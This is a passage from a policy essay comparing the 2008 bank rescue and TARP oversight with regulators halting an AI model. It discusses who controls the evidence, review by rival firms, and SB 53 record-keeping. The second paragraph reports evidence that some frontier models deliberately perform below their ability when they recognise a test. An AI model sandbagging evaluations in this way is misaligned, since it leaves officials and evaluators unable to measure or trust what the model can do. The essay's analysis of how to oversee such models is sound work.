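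In both banking and AI, the firm under scrutiny controls much of the evidence. Officials in 2008 had some independent checks. Examiners could compel banks to produce records, and competing banks had a strong interest in finding losses when they examined Lehman's property assets. Governments could similarly ask rival AI developers to examine a suspect model, but rivals might exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor, and they would see that competitor's valuable secrets.

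AI models present another problem that bank assets such as mortgage securities do not, because they may behave differently when examined. Mehta cites evidence that some frontier models deliberately perform below their ability when they recognise a test. Officials who rely on a single set of tests could therefore receive honest figures from a company and still underestimate what its model can do.

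Investors and auditors could eventually see what happened to the 2008 rescue money. The accounts ruled out some claims, such as that taxpayers would lose most of the $700 billion, though they did not prove that officials had made the right decisions. By contrast, if officials stop an AI model and no disaster follows, the public may never know whether they prevented one. Any harm they avoided would have no market price to compare with the revenue the company can show it lost.

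A later review could still test the model safely and compare the results with what officials believed when they stopped it. For that, officials would have to preserve the model, the test results and a dated statement of their reasons. SB 53 covers a small part of this by requiring developers that redact a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. It does not require officials to keep a similar record of their own decisions, and it creates no counterpart to TARP's special inspector general.
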